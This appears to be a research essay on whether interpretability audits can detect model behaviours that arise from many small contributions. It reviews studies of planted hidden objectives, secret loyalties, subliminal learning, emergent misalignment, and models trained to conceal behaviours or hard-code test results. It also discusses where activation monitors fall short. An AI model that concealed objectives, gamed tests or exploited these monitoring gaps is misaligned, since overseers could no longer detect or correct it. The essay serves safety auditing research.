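All the contributions to a transformer's answer, however small, combine in the final vector, and the log-odds between two possible tokens depend on one direction in that vector. But that direction only shows which token the model is about to produce, which the auditor can already see in the output. A direction helps an audit only if it appears before the answer, on many prompts, and represents something about why the model gives that answer.

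A case from Anthropic suggests that weak cues can combine in this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. One model describes an activation vector, and a second rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

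The researchers used the tool on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Five transcripts, each involving a different language, showed the same pattern. Subtle cues in each prompt had apparently contributed to one persistent representation of the user's native language. The researchers then found a likely source in training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated responses. They did not count the cues or measure how much each contributed, so the case does not show that hundreds of contributions would converge on one representation.

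In another of their experiments, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet and had apparently planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of one activation to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a direction, and added that direction to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The rhyme changed only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be spread across tokens, that it may matter more at a different layer, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect.

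A transformer's design does not require contributions to combine early in the computation. A model could have 1,000 separate behaviors, each with its own trigger and no shared cause. An auditor would then have to find them one by one.

### Whether auditors test the joint effect

Auditors sometimes test the joint effect of changing many coordinates of a model's activations at once. Anthropic's researchers did this when they subtracted the direction for being in a test from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests then rose from 0% to about 8%. The method worked without anyone identifying the neurons involved.

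However, the researchers already suspected that the model recognized tests. Without that suspicion, audits rarely test groups of units. The agent in AuditBench could steer the model with ready-made directions, read SAE features, decode intermediate predictions and ask questions about the model's activations, but it had no tool for removing hundreds of low-ranked units together. So the premise that nobody tests the joint effect is largely true when auditors don't yet know what to look for.

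### Behavior from many weak training signals

The argument matters more if training can produce a behavior from many weak signals. Several studies since 2025 show that it can, at least when researchers design or select the data.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output not in the required format. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. That is a rise of 2.4 in log-odds, or an average of 0.00024 per training example. In a similar experiment, training on numbers written by a misaligned teacher led the student to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

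The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two models share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

The examples may have contributed unequally to the average of 0.00024 per example. Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small share of the tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of the training objective removed most of the transfer, so the signal was more concentrated than a count of training examples would suggest. They also found that the effect was fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

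In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published a case in which the effect of training depended on what the examples meant. They trained a model on about 90 biographical facts, such as a favorite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough to identify him by itself. The trained model adopted his persona and gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the facts.

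This result is less surprising given how weak evidence accumulates. If each fact is only 1.3 times as likely to describe one particular person as someone else, and the facts are independent, then 90 of them multiply the odds in that person's favor by 1.3 to the power of 90, or about 18 billion. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is only 0.26, but 90 such contributions add up to 23.6.

Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) studied small additive effects more directly. They selected subsets of existing preference data, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. Models trained on the subsets acquired particular preferences, answered in a language that did not appear in the data, or took on a persona. They propose that this happens because a model's log-probabilities have an approximately linear structure, so the small effects of separate examples can add up. The same subsets also worked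 on models with different architectures, unlike the number sequences.

Anyone who inspects such data one example at a time could miss the combined effect. But these studies concern how widely a signal is spread across the training data, and the resulting behavior could still depend on a few units inside the model.

### Why the trace inside the model may be concentrated

There is reason to expect diffuse training to leave a concentrated trace, because training adds up the small changes that each example makes to the weights. Suppose each change has a part of size 0.01 that always points the same way and a part of size 1 that points in a random direction. After 10,000 examples, the shared parts add up to 100, while the random parts mostly cancel and also total about 100. After a million examples, the shared total is 10,000 and the random total is about 1,000.

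Many weak signals can therefore add up to one strong, consistent change. The calculation is simplified because it ignores how earlier examples alter the model that later ones act on. A single direction in weight space can also involve millions of weights, and it need not correspond to a single direction in activation space.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a related behavior, emergent misalignment, left a concentrated trace in a model's activations. When they trained a model to give bad advice in a narrow area, such as health, it also gave malicious answers in unrelated areas. They used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after training. A few features stood out, and the researchers described them as representing personas. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model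 give misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the trained models. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behavior.

This result weakens the premise that contributions do not pass through a common direction. The model apparently already represented such characters, so training could easily fit the new data by strengthening that representation. The 90 biographical facts might work the same way, because a model already trained on text about Hitler does not have to learn the persona from scratch.

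The OpenAI study trained models on incorrect advice, some of it obviously wrong and some only subtly. Even a subtly wrong answer is an instance of bad advice, unlike a number sequence or a harmless biographical fact. An SAE also shows only the features it has learned, and its error term may contain the rest of the change. The study shows that broad changes in behavior can have a compact internal cause, but not that hundreds of individually weak signals always produce one.

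More generally, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed, as Sheshadri and colleagues summarize it, that narrow finetuning changes a small, interpretable subset of a model's representations. An AI agent that compared activations before and after finetuning could infer the subject of the training data much more accurately than one that relied on prompting. This is encouraging for audits of models with planted behaviors, but it also means such models may be unusually easy to audit.

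### The hidden-objective model

The best-known audit of this kind is a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, whereas the others could also examine its weights and training data.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to please reward models, the automated graders that score responses during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers trained it in two stages:

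1. They trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The resulting behavior is varied, but the objective behind it is not spread across many units. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the general concept of reward-model bias near the middle of the network, and such features were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. An auditor who examines the features there can find what the behaviors have in common. The game therefore tested whether auditors could find a hidden reason, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find one spread across many units.

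A later attempt to automate the audit shows that even a shared concept can be hard to detect. Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that an AI agent succeeded when it used an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the task using natural language autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder and an SAE on generic data, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. With the autoencoder, the auditor could identify the root cause even without access to the hidden-objective model's training data. In a typical success, after getting the model to add chocolate to a recipe, the auditor read descriptions that linked the choice to known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but none for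 the concept that connected them.

The researchers built the autoencoder from a copy of the model under audit, which had learned from the synthetic documents. This was a realistic advantage, since a company could do the same with its own models. The output of an autoencoder applied to a later layer often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer would have seen separate habits without their common cause. The tool also did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

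### What activation descriptions could still miss

A natural language autoencoder takes the whole activation vector as input, so no single unit has to stand out. It could describe a signal spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates if the signal makes up a large enough part of the vector.

A weak signal is harder to capture. The autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and each description has to fit within 500 tokens. Perfectly describing a signal that accounts for 0.1% of the variance would raise the share explained by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training only weakly rewards including it in a short description. But a signal that accounts for very little variance can still determine the answer, as with the SAE errors discussed earlier.

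The method also reads one activation at a time. If the evidence is spread over many tokens or layers and no single activation combines it, each description will contain at most a faint trace of it. Reading every token takes a lot of compute because each activation requires about 500 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

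The descriptions also often contain false claims about the text, although the themes are more reliable than the details. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight. This helps with a theme that is visible, even faintly, at many tokens, but not with contributions that have different meanings at each token.

### AuditBench

AuditBench covers a much wider range of cases than the hidden-objective game. Its 14 planted behaviors include flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess in one of two ways, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

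The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct. With 16 runs for each model, every figure in this table comes from 896 runs:

| What the investigator could use besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
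| Many answers whose opening words another model supplies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

For the techniques in the top three rows, a helper model wrote varied inputs for the investigator, which otherwise tended to underuse them. None of the three requires access to the model's internals. They succeeded most often on models trained on documents, and their advantage was much smaller on models trained on conversations.

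Tools that use a model's internals helped less. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit overall but sometimes made a clear difference. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE.

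Investigators also missed behaviors when a relevant feature was visible. One set of models responded to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded results. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that the cause was diffuse.

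Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how widely the planted behaviors were spread across units, but there are reasons to think many were compact. They installed each behavior with a rank-64 adapter, which limits the change in each weight matrix it modifies to 64 directions. Such a change can slightly alter every neuron in a layer, so it could look diffuse across neurons and still be easy to describe as a few directions. They also warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which concerning behaviors "emerge more diffusely".

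Text-based tools, which had strong results, respond to what the model writes, regardless of how many units produced it. In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no tool that used internals helped the investigator notice. When the investigator had the model write messages as the user, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. A diffuse internal cause would not stop this kind of test from working, provided that some prompt brings out the behavior.

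### Neurons before and after finetuning

An auditor who has both a finetuned model and its original version can rank units by how much they changed instead of by how active they are, which could help find a diffuse cause. If finetuning added a contribution of 0.02 from each of 1,000 neurons and left the others unchanged, only those 1,000 would be on the list, however small their contributions. In practice, finetuning usually changes many other neurons too, so the relevant ones could still be hard to distinguish.

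In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used this kind of comparison on models with backdoors, in which a trigger sets off a planted behavior, and on models with emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behavior and built auditing methods that work from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors, and that finetuning reuses functions neurons had already learned in the original training.

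Of the audits described here, this one comes closest to a diffuse case, because subliminal learning begins with a signal that is nearly invisible in each training example. If auditors can trace a behavior learned this way to recognizable neurons, then the effects of weak training signals can sometimes be interpreted. But a signal spread across the data may become concentrated in the weights, and finding the neurons behind a behavior does not establish how much of it they produce. To show that the behavior was diffuse, researchers would also have to measure each neuron's share.

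The comparison needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the behavior. It would not help with a behavior that emerged gradually during the original training, unless the developer had saved suitable versions along the way.

None of these four audits appears to have used a planted behavior that researchers had shown to be diffuse inside the model, so neither their successes nor their failures show whether an audit would detect diffuse control.

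### Where the laboratories stand

Two of the main interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team now concentrates on specific safety problems and measures progress on practical tasks. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed a long way off. They also lowered the priority of SAE research after the comparisons with simpler methods described earlier.

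Accepting that some of a model's computation will remain unexplained makes sense for a team investigating a known incident, where evidence for one cause may be enough. It is less helpful for someone who wants to rule out an unknown behavior, because a diffuse cause could lie in the unexplained part. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

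Some readers of the DeepMind post objected that a focus on near-term results discourages the open-ended research behind major scientific advances. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that some of the field should continue such work, and that they cannot rule out its success. But they argue that the next researcher to choose a project would usually do more good with a practical one.

Anthropic described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to explain fully how models work by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to monitor them. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at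 solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is a growing need to investigate the causes of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems.

For monitoring, Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. These tools have an advantage for diffuse control because they read whole activations and do not require any single unit to stand out. However, dividing a model into parts and accounting for all of them, if it ever succeeded, would show more directly that nothing important remained among the small contributions.

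### What an audit report should state

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. When an audit offers an internal explanation for a behavior, a few numbers would let readers judge whether small contributions could change the conclusion:

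- The share of the effect that the reported units explain, on the log-odds scale. The report should give the signed total and the total of the absolute contributions, because opposing contributions can cancel.
- The effective number of contributors, along with the units and baseline the auditor chose. A figure for neurons can differ greatly from one for SAE features.
- The results of group tests. These should include removing the reported units together and, separately, removing or averaging out the remaining units.
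- The smallest joint effect that the tests could have detected.

Suppose an auditor reports the top 50 units in each of the three invented models from earlier. Each model starts with log-odds of 5, and its units' contributions sum to 20.

| Model | Share of absolute total in the top 50 | Effective number | Log-odds after removing all other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 1,000 | −14 |
| Lopsided | 52% | 4 | −4.5 |
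| Cancelling | 5% | 1,000 | −10 to −20 |

The group test shows that the lopsided model needs more than its top 50 units, even though its effective number is 4. In the cancelling model, the result depends on which 50 units the auditor lists. Readers could anticipate this dependence if the report gave the absolute total of 100 beside the signed total of 20.

A small maximum effect for each unit does not rule out a large joint effect, as with the limits from attribution patching. If each of the 450,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B added just 0.001 to the log-odds of an answer, the total would be 450.

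These figures can only be calculated for a known behavior, because they divide its effect among the units. An auditor who has found no suspicious behavior can still report which prompts, tokens and layers the audit covered, how much of the activations its tools reconstructed, and whether those tools have ever detected a planted behavior known to be diffuse. The tools used in the audits described above do not appear to have detected one.
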